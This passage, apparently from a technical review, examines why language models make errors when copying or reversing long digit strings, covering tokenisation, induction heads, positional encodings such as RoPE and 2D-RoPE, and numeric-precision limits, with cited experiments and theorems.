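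To find out whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva edited them. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with 375, and at layer 3 moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 modulo 10. Editing the tens digit this way should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of trials for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and units digits. A linear edit used for comparison succeeded less than 1% of the time. About half of the outputs were at least close, for example with the right digit changed but off by one. This is one of the few experiments that come near to copying, since the right answer is the number in the prompt. The low rate of exact answers suggests that the circles carry only part of the information the model uses. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number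 in other forms, or may have already passed some of the information on before layer 3.

To write a token that mixes sources, a model also has to assemble it from separate digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B that handle the units, tens and hundreds of a sum more or less independently. While the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, and the model answered 573. Such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B the rates were lower, at 15% to 33.5%. None of the sums involved carrying. They also found such groups in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 is about to write a three-digit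 sum, probes can decode all three digits. In Gemma and Mistral, which both use single-digit tokens, probes decode the next digit well and the last digit poorly. A model with three-digit tokens must have three digits ready at once, which makes each step harder, but it takes a third as many steps.

Language models are better at identifying which characters a token contains than at locating them. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on English strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models averaged 77% accuracy when counting how often a letter occurs, 44% when giving the position of its first occurrence and 32% when giving the position of its last. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven, the length of the token containing the letter predicted errors in locating it better than any other property measured. The correlations were about −0.25, so token length accounts for about 6% of the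 variation in whether an answer was right. For several weaker models, another property predicted errors better.

Reversing a token requires knowing the position of each character in it, so longer tokens may be harder to reverse. The effect is probably smaller for numbers, because number tokens have at most three characters, there are only about a thousand of them, and each appears very often in training, whereas many word fragments are long and rare.

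### What happens at the cuts in addition

Much of the evidence on how the cut affects errors comes from addition. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding numbers of 7 to 9 digits, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Without commas, the tokeniser cut each number from the left. Commas in the usual places forced it to cut from the right, and accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, so the familiar look of commas doesn't explain the gain. Separators did not help when they were placed so that the tokeniser still cut from the left. In a few of those runs, the model also made an error relevant to copying, sometimes adding zeros to the end of its input numbers as if to fill up a short final group.

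Nearly all the damage came from sums that were longer than the numbers added. In the expanded test GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right. Its first three digits were always correct, and whenever it wrote a wrong answer of the right length, the fourth digit was wrong. Singh and Strouse found this very surprising and suspected that the tokens of the sum no longer lined up with those of the inputs. Their own example shows how:

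$$830|208|0 \;+\; 352|945|6 \;=\; 118|315|36$$

The first pair of input tokens, with a carry from the second, gives 1183. The first output token holds only 118, so the 3 goes into the next token, in front of digits from the second pair. The model therefore has to bring in this fourth digit from a different pair of tokens, just as it has to take the 6 in 876 from a different source token than the 8 and 7. This is the most direct evidence that mixing digits from different tokens causes errors, but it comes from addition and from 2023 models. The effect was already smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo.

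The same study also contains evidence that a model from 2023 could already combine digits from different tokens, at least when copying numbers of 7 to 9 digits in their original order. Singh and Strouse showed GPT-3.5 examples in which the problem first appears without commas and is then repeated with them. Rewriting 830|208|0 as 8,302,080 requires writing 302 with digits from the end of one token and the start of the next. After repeating the problem with commas, the model answered almost as accurately as when it had received the commas from the start, which would not have been possible if it had often miscopied the numbers.

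*AI-rithmetic* tested longer numbers and newer models. It had each model add 100 pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. It counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. It then looked for cycles in the misalignment rate using a Fourier transform, which breaks a curve into regular waves. The transform showed a peak at a period of three digits for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all use tokens of up to three digits. It showed no such peak for Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens.

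This is the closest existing result to the prediction for reversal, but it must have a different cause. The two numbers in each sum had the same length, so their tokens lined up whatever that length was. When the sum has an extra digit, the output shifts by one place, which also happens at every length. Mixing during addition therefore doesn't depend on length modulo 3, but whether the last token is short does. *AI-rithmetic* suggests that tokens with varying numbers of digits make misalignment worse. A short last token might also cause trouble in reversal, where the model has to start from it.

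Hugging Face found a cycle of three digits in Llama 3 8B as well, when it compared cutting numbers from the left and from the right on sums with an extra digit. Cutting from the right, with no retraining, raised average accuracy in addition from 0.699 to 0.791 but made no significant difference to subtraction, multiplication or division. It may not help with reversal either.

### Errors in models with single-digit tokens

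A model with one token per digit still makes errors, even though it has no digits to recover from a longer token or mix together. The models with single-digit tokens in *AI-rithmetic* tended to make more misalignment errors overall than the others. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also tested with a tool that let it compute the sum in a short program. Some of its remaining errors came from miscopying the program's answer, though *AI-rithmetic* doesn't count these cases.

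Hugging Face's results seem to show the opposite. It trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same data, each with a different tokeniser, and tested them on simple arithmetic. On three-digit numbers, the model with single-digit tokens scored 0.26, compared with 0.11 for three-digit tokens grouped from the right and 0.07 for those grouped from the left. This comparison isolates the effect of the tokeniser much better than *AI-rithmetic* does, because the commercial models in that paper differ in many other ways. But Hugging Face's numbers had at most five digits. In a 100-digit number, a model with single-digit tokens has to distinguish 100 positions, while one with three-digit tokens has to distinguish 34. Plausibly, single-digit tokens help when the main difficulty is reading the digits, and longer tokens help when it is finding the right position, which is even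 harder when digits repeat.

Tokenisation therefore explains very little about digit errors when the copy has the same format as the source. GPT-OSS 120B, which has tokens of up to three digits, reproduced every number in Haque and colleagues' lists of 100 long decimals. Longer tokens may even help, because the model has fewer steps in which it could make a mistake. Tokenisation matters more when the format changes, but the GPT-3.5 result suggests that models can handle that too, at least for short numbers.

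For reversal, tokenisation can't be the main explanation. De Langis and colleagues put commas between the digits, so that every digit was its own token in both tasks, and still found a large gap between copying and reversal. In numbers without separators, mixing may add errors at two lengths out of three, but nobody has measured how many. Putting thousands separators in the source would help to distinguish the possible causes. If the source is 12,345,678 and the model has to answer without commas, the source tokens are 12, 345 and 678 and the output tokens are 876, 543 and 21. Each output token then reverses a single source token, whatever the number's length. If errors vary with length in a cycle of three and the cycle disappears when the source has these commas, that would point to mixing. If the cycle remained, short tokens would be the likelier cause.

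## Finding the next digit when copying

Suppose a model is halfway through copying 58213964, with one token per digit. It has written 5821, and attention has to bring the 3 from the source to the current position. Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding it. In *context matching*, the model takes the last few tokens it has written, finds where they occur in the source, and copies the token that follows. In *position-based retrieval*, it copies the fifth token of the source because it has already written four, regardless of which tokens surround it. Both methods copy 58213964 correctly, but they fail on different numbers.

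### Context matching

Context matching takes two attention steps. In an early layer, a head adds the identity of the previous token to the vector at each position, so the vector at the source's 3 also records that a 1 came before it. In a later layer, a second head, called the *induction head*, forms its query from the 1 the model has just written and its keys from those records. The query matches the key at the 3, and the head copies the 3. The induction head doesn't use the distance between source and copy, so in principle it works the same way for short and long numbers.

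One digit of context is enough here because 58213964 contains only one 1. In a random 100-digit number every digit occurs about ten times, so the model has to match several tokens at once. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed how a two-layer transformer could do this. In their construction, the first layer combines the last $n$ tokens at each position into a kind of fingerprint. The second layer finds the earlier place with the same fingerprint and outputs the token that came next. This copies any string in which no stretch of $n$ tokens occurs twice. For a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from $D$ symbols, the probability of a repeat, and so of an error, is below

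$$L^2 D^{-n}.$$

For 100 digits and a context of five digits, this bound is 0.1, and each additional digit of context divides it by ten. Longer contexts also require little extra model width, since the width only has to grow in proportion to $n \log D$.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters, and tested whether they had learned this method. They took random strings and overwrote one stretch with a copy of another, usually leaving different letters after the two copies. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference to accuracy, but duplicates of five or more lowered it. Overall, the models performed like a program that looks up the last five letters. These models used a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads attend only to the last few tokens and the others attend to all tokens but get no information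 about position. The researchers had designed Hard-ALiBi for this kind of matching, so the result is weaker evidence about models with RoPE.

### How repeats mislead the match

In the number 3582175829, the digits 582 occur twice, followed first by 1 and then by 9. Once a model that matches three digits has written 3582, both occurrences match equally well. If the head attends to the second one, the model writes 9, reaches the end of the source and stops at 35829, with five digits missing. The opposite mistake can happen when the copy reaches the second 582. If the head attends to the first one, the model writes 17582 again before the 9. In both cases, the number of missing or extra digits equals the distance between the two occurrences. The head may also split its attention between both and return a blend of 1 and 9.

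A random 100-digit number contains, on average, about 4.8 pairs of identical three-digit windows. It has 98 windows of three consecutive digits, which make $98 \times 97 / 2 = 4{,}753$ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being identical. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes splits the same number into 33 three-digit tokens and one single digit. The three-digit tokens make only 528 pairs, so about 0.5 pairs are identical on average.

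| Context that the model matches | Places in a 100-digit number | Identical pairs expected |
|---|---|---|
| Three single-digit tokens | 98 | 4.8 |
| Five single-digit tokens | 96 | 0.05 |
| One three-digit token | 33 | 0.5 |
| Two three-digit tokens | 32 | 0.0005 |

Chunking can help copying because each token carries more context and the model has fewer positions to confuse. It doesn't help much with repetitive numbers. The tokeniser cuts 700000000007 as 700|000|000|007, and the two middle tokens are as hard to tell apart as single zeros.

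Larger pretrained models must do more than match five tokens, as earlier results imply. In the digit-span lists of de Langis and colleagues, commas separated the digits, so the last five tokens before a new digit contain at most two digits. A random list of 50 digits has about a dozen pairs of identical two-digit windows. A model that matched only five tokens would therefore make mistakes in nearly every list, but the six models rarely did. GPT-OSS 120B also copied lists of 100 long decimals perfectly. Such a list contains around 800 full three-digit tokens, with about 320 identical pairs among them, so the model can't have relied on matching a single token, though matching two would usually be enough. These models either match longer contexts or also use positions.

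### The copying distance

Let the source occupy positions 1 to $n$, and let $d$ separator tokens stand between the source and the copy (a line break, say, or the markers around a chat message). A model predicts each token from the position just before it, so it predicts the $k$-th token of the copy at position $n + d + k - 1$. The token it needs is at position $k$. The distance between them is

$$(n + d + k - 1) - k = n + d - 1.$$

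The $k$ cancels out, so the distance stays the same throughout one copy but changes with the number's length. With single-digit tokens and three separator tokens, the model has to look back 10 places for an 8-digit number, 52 for a 50-digit number and 102 for a 100-digit number.

Before a head can attend that far back, the model has to compute the distance. It could use the separators to locate the start of the source and the start of the copy. One head would measure how far the current position is from the start of the copy, and another would attend to the source token equally far from the start of the source. If the measurement is off by one, the model skips or repeats a digit. Repeated digits in the source number don't cause errors in a model that works purely by position.

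Attention patterns don't distinguish the two methods on a number without repeats, because both methods attend to the correct source token, $n + d - 1$ places back, at every step. The methods differ only when the source contains repeats or has an unfamiliar length, so the tests that follow use unusual strings.

### Frontier models on repetitive strings

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and other frontier models two-symbol strings that were 128 to 4,095 symbols long. Having only two symbols already makes matching hard, because it takes a longer context to make repeats rare. That context is about 19 symbols in a random binary string of 1,000 symbols, compared with six digits in a string of 1,000 random digits.

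The strings were even more repetitive than that. In one kind, 95% of the symbols were the same. Another kind started as a single symbol, and each round replaced the string with two copies of itself separated by a random symbol. After a few rounds, long stretches occurred many times, and only the random symbols between them differed. Wen and colleagues chose symbols that each model's tokeniser keeps as single tokens, so chunks of varying length can't explain the errors.

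The second task, which uses simulated measurements, is closer to copying long numbers. Each list held 200 to 500 values with two decimals, taken from signals such as a pendulum or a triangle wave, and the models had to rewrite it as a Python list. The signals repeat after 2 to 10 values, so a list of 500 repeats the same cycle at least 50 times. A model that loses its place would still write plausible numbers, but it would write too many or too few.

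On both tasks, every model's accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. A constant error rate per token would also make accuracy fall with length, so Wen and colleagues ran another test using only strings of 1,000 symbols. They made each string by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. More flips make the string less regular. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus (DeepSeek V4 Pro was not in this test) all copied the irregular strings more accurately than the regular ones.

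Context matching can explain this result, but a constant error rate per token can't. In a nearly regular string, the context before a flipped symbol also occurs in many places where the next symbol is not flipped. Most matches therefore point to the wrong symbol.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, frontier models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 wrote far too many in one recorded case and stopped too early in another.

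### Evidence from small trained models

Both length and repetition make copying worse in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Wen and colleagues conjecture that these models mix context matching with position-based retrieval. Outsiders can't inspect the models' attention, so Wen and colleagues sought more direct evidence by training small transformers on strings of up to 100 binary symbols.

Models trained on random strings copied other random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings with one dominant symbol, which suggests that they had learned to match contexts. Models trained on strings with varying proportions of the two symbols, including very lopsided ones, copied all kinds of strings almost perfectly up to the training length, but failed on longer strings with RoPE and the other standard positional encodings. So the method a model learns depends on its training data. Matching contexts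 nearly always works on random strings, so training on them does little to make a model learn positions.

Wen and colleagues then examined the attention of a two-layer RoPE model when it failed on a string of 100 symbols. In the first layer, some of the attention went to the markers around the source, which a model would need if it measured positions from landmarks. Other attention ran along diagonals, at a fixed distance behind the current position, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of an induction head. In the second layer, the misplaced attention near the correct source token recurred at regular intervals. On a string longer than any in training, the attention to the markers became patchy, then broke down once the copy passed the training length.

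These maps are consistent with a mixture, but they are not strong evidence for it. They show a few failed strings in one tiny model, and they can't show whether removing a particular pattern would prevent the errors. The diagonals are ambiguous too, because a head that retrieves by position also attends at a fixed distance within one copy.

Wen and colleagues also proved two theorems about what transformers can do in principle. One is that no single-layer transformer can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols if its positional encoding depends only on the distances between tokens, as RoPE does. Roughly, this is because a query in the first layer depends only on the current token, so the model can't adjust where it attends based on the length of the source.

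A RoPE transformer with two layers can do this. The first layer works out positions relative to the markers, and the second uses them to find the source token. If $\rho$ limits the overall size of the parameters, suitable parameters exist for all lengths up to the order of $\rho^2 / \log \rho$. Commercial models have far more than two layers, so their failures are probably not due to a lack of capacity. Training apparently leads them to other solutions. The theorem does not prove that training can find suitable parameters, and Wen and colleagues say there is still no full theory of why deeper RoPE models fail.

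### Rows and columns instead of a single line

If copying errors come from a distance that changes with length, a different positional encoding could prevent them. Wen and colleagues propose *2D-RoPE*, which gives each token a row and a column. Each line break starts a new row, and the column number counts tokens from the start of the row. Half of each query and key rotates with the row, and the other half with the column.

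When the source is on one line and the copy is on the next, every token of the copy is the same number of columns from its source token, however long the source is. A head can therefore attend to the previous line at a fixed column offset. The offset still depends on how many tokens come before the number on its line. That number of tokens was constant in the theorems and the small experiments, but a user can put a number anywhere in a sentence.

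With this encoding, one-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings more than 1,000 times as long without error. Wen and colleagues also trained language models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, changing only the positional encoding, and then fine-tuned them on lopsided binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. Here are the shares of strings that the largest models copied perfectly.

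| Positional encoding | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE and 2D-RoPE in alternate layers | 100% | 73.6% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

This comparison is fair and shows that positional encoding strongly affects copying beyond the training length. The choice of encoding had almost no effect on common-sense questions, where the 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8 and the RoPE model 45.9. As a control, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing RoPE model, on the same copying data. It still failed, which indicates that training on copying is not enough by itself.

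The results for recursive strings are less usable because the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores. At 8K tokens, the largest 2D-RoPE model scores 87.3% in one set and 1.8% in the other. The 2D-RoPE models also beat GPT-5.5 and the other frontier models, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because only the 2D-RoPE models had trained specifically on copying.

2D-RoPE relies on line breaks, and it lost most of its advantage when Wen and colleagues replaced the line break between source and copy with an asterisk. A variant that learns where rows begin kept the advantage, but they have not yet tried this variant in large-scale training. They also did not test any of these models on long random numbers, where the gain may be small because matching already works well.

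### Knowing when to stop

When a number repeats a single digit, choosing the next digit is easy, but stopping at the right point is hard. A copy of 300 sevens has to end after the 300th, but the last few tokens look the same after 299, 300 or 301 sevens. Three-digit tokens don't solve the problem, because the number then becomes 100 identical tokens of 777.

RoPE gives limited help here because it changes how much attention each token gets, but not the values that attention returns. In the first layer, identical tokens have identical values, so a head gets the same result from the sevens however it spreads a given amount of attention over them. Only the attention that goes to other tokens, such as the marker at the start of the source, can carry information about position.

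*Copying Under Repetition* proves that some models must fail on long runs because of rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a running sum of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. To compute attention, a model adds up one contribution per token. In a long run of sevens, all but the nearest tokens make the same contribution, and the rounded sum eventually stops changing.

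From then on, further sevens produce identical vectors in the first layer. The second layer therefore receives identical inputs, and its own sums stop changing a little later. The same happens in every layer above, so once the run is long enough, one more seven no longer changes the logits. If the model correctly writes the last seven, the logits are the same at the next step, so it writes another seven where it should have stopped and keeps writing sevens until it runs out of space.

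The length at which this must have happened is at most

$$\kappa = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D} \left(\bar n_\ell + 2^p\right),$$

where $D$ is now the number of layers and $p$ the number of bits. $\bar n_\ell$ is the distance beyond which the positional encoding in layer $\ell$ treats all tokens alike. For the theorem to apply, $\kappa$ has to be small compared with the lengths that the model is meant to copy. At 16 bits, $2^p$ is 65,536 for each layer, so the proof guarantees nothing about a run of 3,000 letters, although the sums may get stuck much earlier.

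The proof also assumes that the computer adds the contributions strictly from left to right, rounding after each addition, and that the positional encoding only adds a term to the attention score that becomes constant beyond some distance. The second assumption holds for models with no positional encoding (NoPE) and some versions of ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to distance. It doesn't hold for RoPE, so the proof doesn't explain the failures of models that use it.

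RoPE models still copied poorly in training experiments. *Copying Under Repetition* trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many with long runs, and tested them near that length. The table gives the average share of perfect copies over three training runs.

| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 75.0% | 0% | 4.9% |
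| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Value rotation (two layers) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The RoPE figure for strings of a single letter is only a rough estimate, because it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 36.7 percentage points. The pattern resembles that of frontier models, which copy random strings easily but struggle with long runs of one character. The result shows that a RoPE transformer can have this weakness even at lengths it has trained on, but it doesn't show that frontier models have it for the same reason.

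The design in the last row of the table makes positions explicit. Its first layer rotates the values that attention returns. Each position attends to the nearest marker before it, either the start of the source or the start of the copy, and gets back a vector whose angle depends on its distance from the marker. Each head has its own period, which is the number of tokens after which the vector returns to the same angle. The trained models had four heads with the prime periods 5, 7, 11 and 13, so together the heads give the remainders when the distance is divided by each of these numbers.

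The 58th letter of the copy has the remainders 3, 2, 3 and 6. The next letter to copy is the 59th letter of the source, which has the remainders 4, 3, 4 and 7. In the theoretical construction, the second layer finds it by looking for the token whose remainders are all one step further on, without matching any letters. If the source has ended, that token is the end marker, so the model uses the same rule to stop.

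No two distances below $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$ have the same four remainders, but distances 1 and 5,006 do. The trained models were perfect at every tested length up to 2,000, the longest in training, and averaged at least 98% between 2,008 and 5,000. At 5,008, accuracy on random letters fell to 0.35%. This collapse at the predicted length is strong evidence that the trained models used the remainders, much better than an attention map. The limit of 5,005 comes from the choice of primes, and more or larger primes would raise it. By the theorem, two layers with about $\log N / \log\log N$ heads are enough for any chosen maximum length $N$.

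### Long inputs and lost counts

Attention also gets harder to concentrate as the input grows, because its weights add up to 1. Suppose the right source token scores 5 points higher than every other token. With 10 other tokens it gets 94% of the attention, with 100 it gets 60%, and with 1,000 it gets only 13%. To keep its share constant, the score gap must grow with the logarithm of the input length.

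*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) examines long runs of a repeated token by comparing two inputs that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. As the inputs get longer, their final vectors become more alike, until the difference is too small for the computer's limited precision to represent. The model then has to give both inputs the same answer. The proof assumes that positional information fades to nothing with distance, which RoPE doesn't guarantee because its rotations continue at any distance.

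Gemma 7B, an open-weight model that does use RoPE, nevertheless showed the effect. When the task was to count the ones in a row, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of precision at around 50 ones. Rows of varied digits had to be longer before the difference became that small. The vectors also became alike when the task was to copy a number made of ones, but putting a comma after every third digit kept them distinct.

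In this experiment, Barbero and colleagues measured vectors but did not check whether the copies were right. Commas may help less than the vectors suggest, because 111,111,111 still repeats, so context matching can find the wrong position. In a separate test, they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in 0. It began to answer 1 instead of 0 when the row was about 300 digits long. It did much better when the 0 came first and they asked for the first digit.

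A model could also lose its place in a run because it loses count. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count the items in lists such as "a, a, a". They lengthened the lists until each model was no longer reliable, and called that limit its Stable Counting Capacity. Every model's limit was far below the length of text it accepts.

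Each model counted almost perfectly up to its limit, then its answers abruptly jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. In Gemma 3 27B, whose internals Dai and Fan could examine, a simple linear readout tracked the count until the length at which the answers went wrong. Letting models reason used several times as many tokens but raised the limit little, if at all. Changing the letter or separator also shifted the limit for several models, which suggests that they don't have one general counter. About 5% of all answers contained no valid number, and some were blank, like Qwen3.5's answers when it had to copy long runs.

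However, a model can copy a list without knowing how many items it contains, by matching contexts or by comparing positions with the markers. Gemma 3 27B made its first counting error at 27 items, but its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, copied lists of 50 random digits almost perfectly. Limited counting ability is therefore a poor explanation for errors in varied numbers. It is a more plausible explanation for errors in a long row of zeros, where the model has few other cues. If so, a model's copies of such rows should become too long or too short near the length at which it stops counting reliably. Dai and Fan tested only counting, and *Copying Under Repetition* tested only copying, so neither study can confirm this.

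## Finding the next digit when reversing

When a model copies 58213964, it moves through the source and the answer in the same direction, so each digit it writes is the same distance from its source digit. To reverse the number, it has to start at the end of the source and move backwards while still writing the answer forwards, so this distance grows with each digit.

### A distance that grows by two

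As in copying, with $n$ single-digit tokens in the source and $d$ separator tokens after it, the model predicts the $k$-th digit of the answer at position $n + d + k - 1$. The digit it needs is the $k$-th from the end of the source, at position $n + 1 - k$. The distance between them is

$$(n + d + k - 1) - (n + 1 - k) = d + 2k - 2.$$

This time the length $n$ cancels out and $k$ remains. Here are the distances with three separator tokens.

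| Digit of the answer | Copying 8 digits | Copying 50 digits | Reversing 8 digits | Reversing 50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 10 | 52 | 5 | 5 |
| 8th | 10 | 52 | 17 | 17 |
| 50th | – | 52 | – | 101 |

The first digit of the reversed number is easy to find because it is always $d$ tokens back, however long the number is. The distance then grows by two tokens with each digit, so a head that attends at a fixed distance can fetch the first digit but none of the others. In the digit-span lists, which have a comma token after every digit, the distance grows by four tokens per digit.

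RoPE makes attention depend on distance, so a head that reverses by position needs a query that favours a different distance at each step. An earlier layer has to compute $k$, for example from how far the current token is from the start of the answer, and a later layer has to turn $k$ into a distance. If $k$ is one too high, the head reads the digit two places to the left of the correct one. Encodings with rows and columns, which helped a lot with copying, don't remove this problem, because the source column moves left as the answer column moves right.

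The model could also use positions instead of distances. In copying, it can label each source digit with its position from the start and look for the matching label. Reversal requires the position from the end, but attention only covers earlier tokens, so while processing a source digit the model has no information about how many digits will follow. It has to wait until the source ends and then compute the position $n + 1 - k$ by subtraction. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a hand-built transformer that reverses words in this way. Each key holds a position number, the query at each step holds the number of the slot to copy, and a single attention head matches them and copies the slot's contents. This proves that a transformer can reverse by position, but not that training would find this method.

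The two methods should fail differently on numbers longer than those in training. Suppose a model that works with distances has practised on numbers of up to 50 digits. When it reverses a 100-digit number, it can find the first 50 digits of the answer using familiar distances, so errors should begin in the second half. A model that works with places should make errors from the start, because even the first digit of the answer comes from a place it hasn't practised on.

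*Position Coupling* (2024) tested models that didn't have to work out where the next digit was. It gave each digit of the answer the same position number as its source digit, so the next digit to write was always one number away. One-layer models trained on strings of up to 40 digits then copied and reversed strings of up to 300 with near-perfect exact-match accuracy. Models without a positional encoding, or with ordinary position numbers that began at a random value, failed at both tasks once the strings were longer than those in training. In these small models, tracking positions was the main obstacle to handling longer strings in either direction. A chat model can't use this method because someone has to know the task in advance to assign the numbers.

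It is also unclear whether position tracking is harder in reversal. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) trained small models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Its method draws position numbers at random from a much larger range and keeps them in order, so even short training strings include high position numbers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

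| Encoding | Reversing, ordinary | Copying, ordinary | Reversing, randomised | Copying, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine | 50.6 | 50.7 | 75.6 | 72.4 |
| Relative | 58.3 | 51.7 | 95.1 | 75.1 |
| ALiBi | 62.3 | 51.3 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| RoPE | 51.9 | 50.9 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

Scores near 50 look like guessing between two symbols. Where the models scored higher, they did at least as well at reversal as at copying, and much better at reversal when they used randomised relative encodings. One possible reason is that reversal starts with short distances, however long the input is.

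### Finding the digit before

The other route uses the digits themselves. The model looks in the source for the digit it has just written and writes the digit before it. Attention heads called *anti-induction heads* do this. Like induction heads, they use a record, stored at each token, of the token before it, but they match the token and copy the record, whereas induction heads match the record and copy the token. If the model has written 46 as the start of the reversal of 58213964, the head finds the 6 in the source and copies the 9 recorded there, so the model writes 9 next.

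This works as long as no digit occurs twice. The reversal of 47279 is 97274. After writing 97, the model has to find the digit before 7 in the source, but the source has two 7s, one after a 4 and one after a 2. If the head picks the 7 after the 4, the model writes 4, reaches the beginning of the number and stops at 974, two digits short. The same ambiguity arises after 9727. If the head picks the later 7 again, the model writes a second 2 and may finish with 9727274, two digits too long.

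So the anti-induction route predicts omissions and insertions, and the number of missing or extra digits should equal the distance between two occurrences of the same digit. A single digit can go missing only if two equal digits are adjacent, as when 4775 becomes 574. The route doesn't predict an isolated substitution, such as reversing 47279 to 97374, or a swap of neighbours, such as reversing it to 97724. Every pair of adjacent digits it produces must also occur in the source in the opposite order, and 47279 contains neither 37 nor 77. This is a simple test for short numbers, but it gets weaker for long ones because a random 100-digit number contains about 63 of the 100 possible pairs.

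Any number with more than ten digits has to repeat a digit, so a model that matches single digits will soon find more than one match. Matching two digits would be enough for 47279, where the pair 79 occurs only once, but this is harder than in copying. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the second 7 can't record the 9 that follows it, and the pair is available only from the 9 onwards. After writing 97, the model would have to find 79, attend to its 9 and fetch the digit two places before that 9. With a context of $m$ digits, it has to match all of them in the opposite order and then go back $m$ places. A transformer can do this in principle, but the attention heads it needs are unlikely to be very useful for ordinary text.

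Small models do learn the simple version. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style transformers to copy strings in which every token was different, then converted them into short programs. Their method rewrites a network as a program, often an enormous one, whose variables stand for tokens and positions, then removes every part that doesn't affect the output. They accept the shortened program if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They found an induction program for copying forwards and its counterpart, an anti-induction program, for copying backwards.

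These programs give a much more complete description of what the networks compute than an attention map does. But the networks were tiny, had learned a single task and used absolute positional encodings, which give each position its own vector. They also never had to choose between two occurrences of the same digit, such as two 7s.

### Forward and backward copying in pretrained models

The best evidence from larger models comes from *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), which compared copying and reversal on strings with and without repeated tokens. It tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion). The strings consisted of letters and digits separated by spaces, so that each character was its own token. The tests used 1,500 strings at each of five lengths (10, 20, 30, 40 and 50), and each prompt contained five worked examples.

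Copying forwards was nearly perfect, even with repeated tokens. Reversal was worse in every model, with every prompt style and at every length, though Veitsman and colleagues show the size of the gap only in graphs. The gap was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, but it didn't disappear. It also remained when the prompt contained examples but no instruction, so the models weren't simply misunderstanding a word like "reverse".

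The same study included a one-step task in which the model saw a string, then a query token from it, and had to return the token just before or just after the query token. All the models were worse at returning the token before. When the query token occurred several times and the prompt asked for the neighbour of its first or last occurrence, the models did poorly in both directions, but were again worse at returning the token before.

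Veitsman and colleagues also had models copy and reverse lists of lines from the history of a software project, each beginning with a seven-character code. The Llama models copied lists of 10 to 25 lines almost perfectly but were less accurate when reversing them. The comparison excludes the Qwen models because they got at most 10% right even with five lines. Reversing the order of the lines resembles reversing a number chunk by chunk, since the text inside each line stays the same.

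In theory, there is no reason for models to be worse at reversing than at copying. Veitsman and colleagues studied whether the two tasks can be written in C-RASP[pos], a restricted programming language whose main operation counts earlier positions that meet some condition. Earlier work proved that if a task has a program in this language, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones, under an idealised model of training and with absolute or no positional encodings. Copying and reversing both have such programs for strings without repeats, but not for strings with repeats. The proof that no program exists considers two people who each hold half of the text. If there were a program, they could work out the result by exchanging an amount of information that grows only with the logarithm of the length, but copying an arbitrary string takes far more. Long numbers always contain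 repeats, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn to copy or reverse them.

Small transformers trained from scratch with absolute positions matched these predictions. Models with RoPE that were trained directly on copying or reversing strings without repeats didn't generalise perfectly to longer ones. Veitsman and colleagues got the predicted result by instead training models to find a single neighbour and applying them repeatedly.

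### What fine-tuning changed

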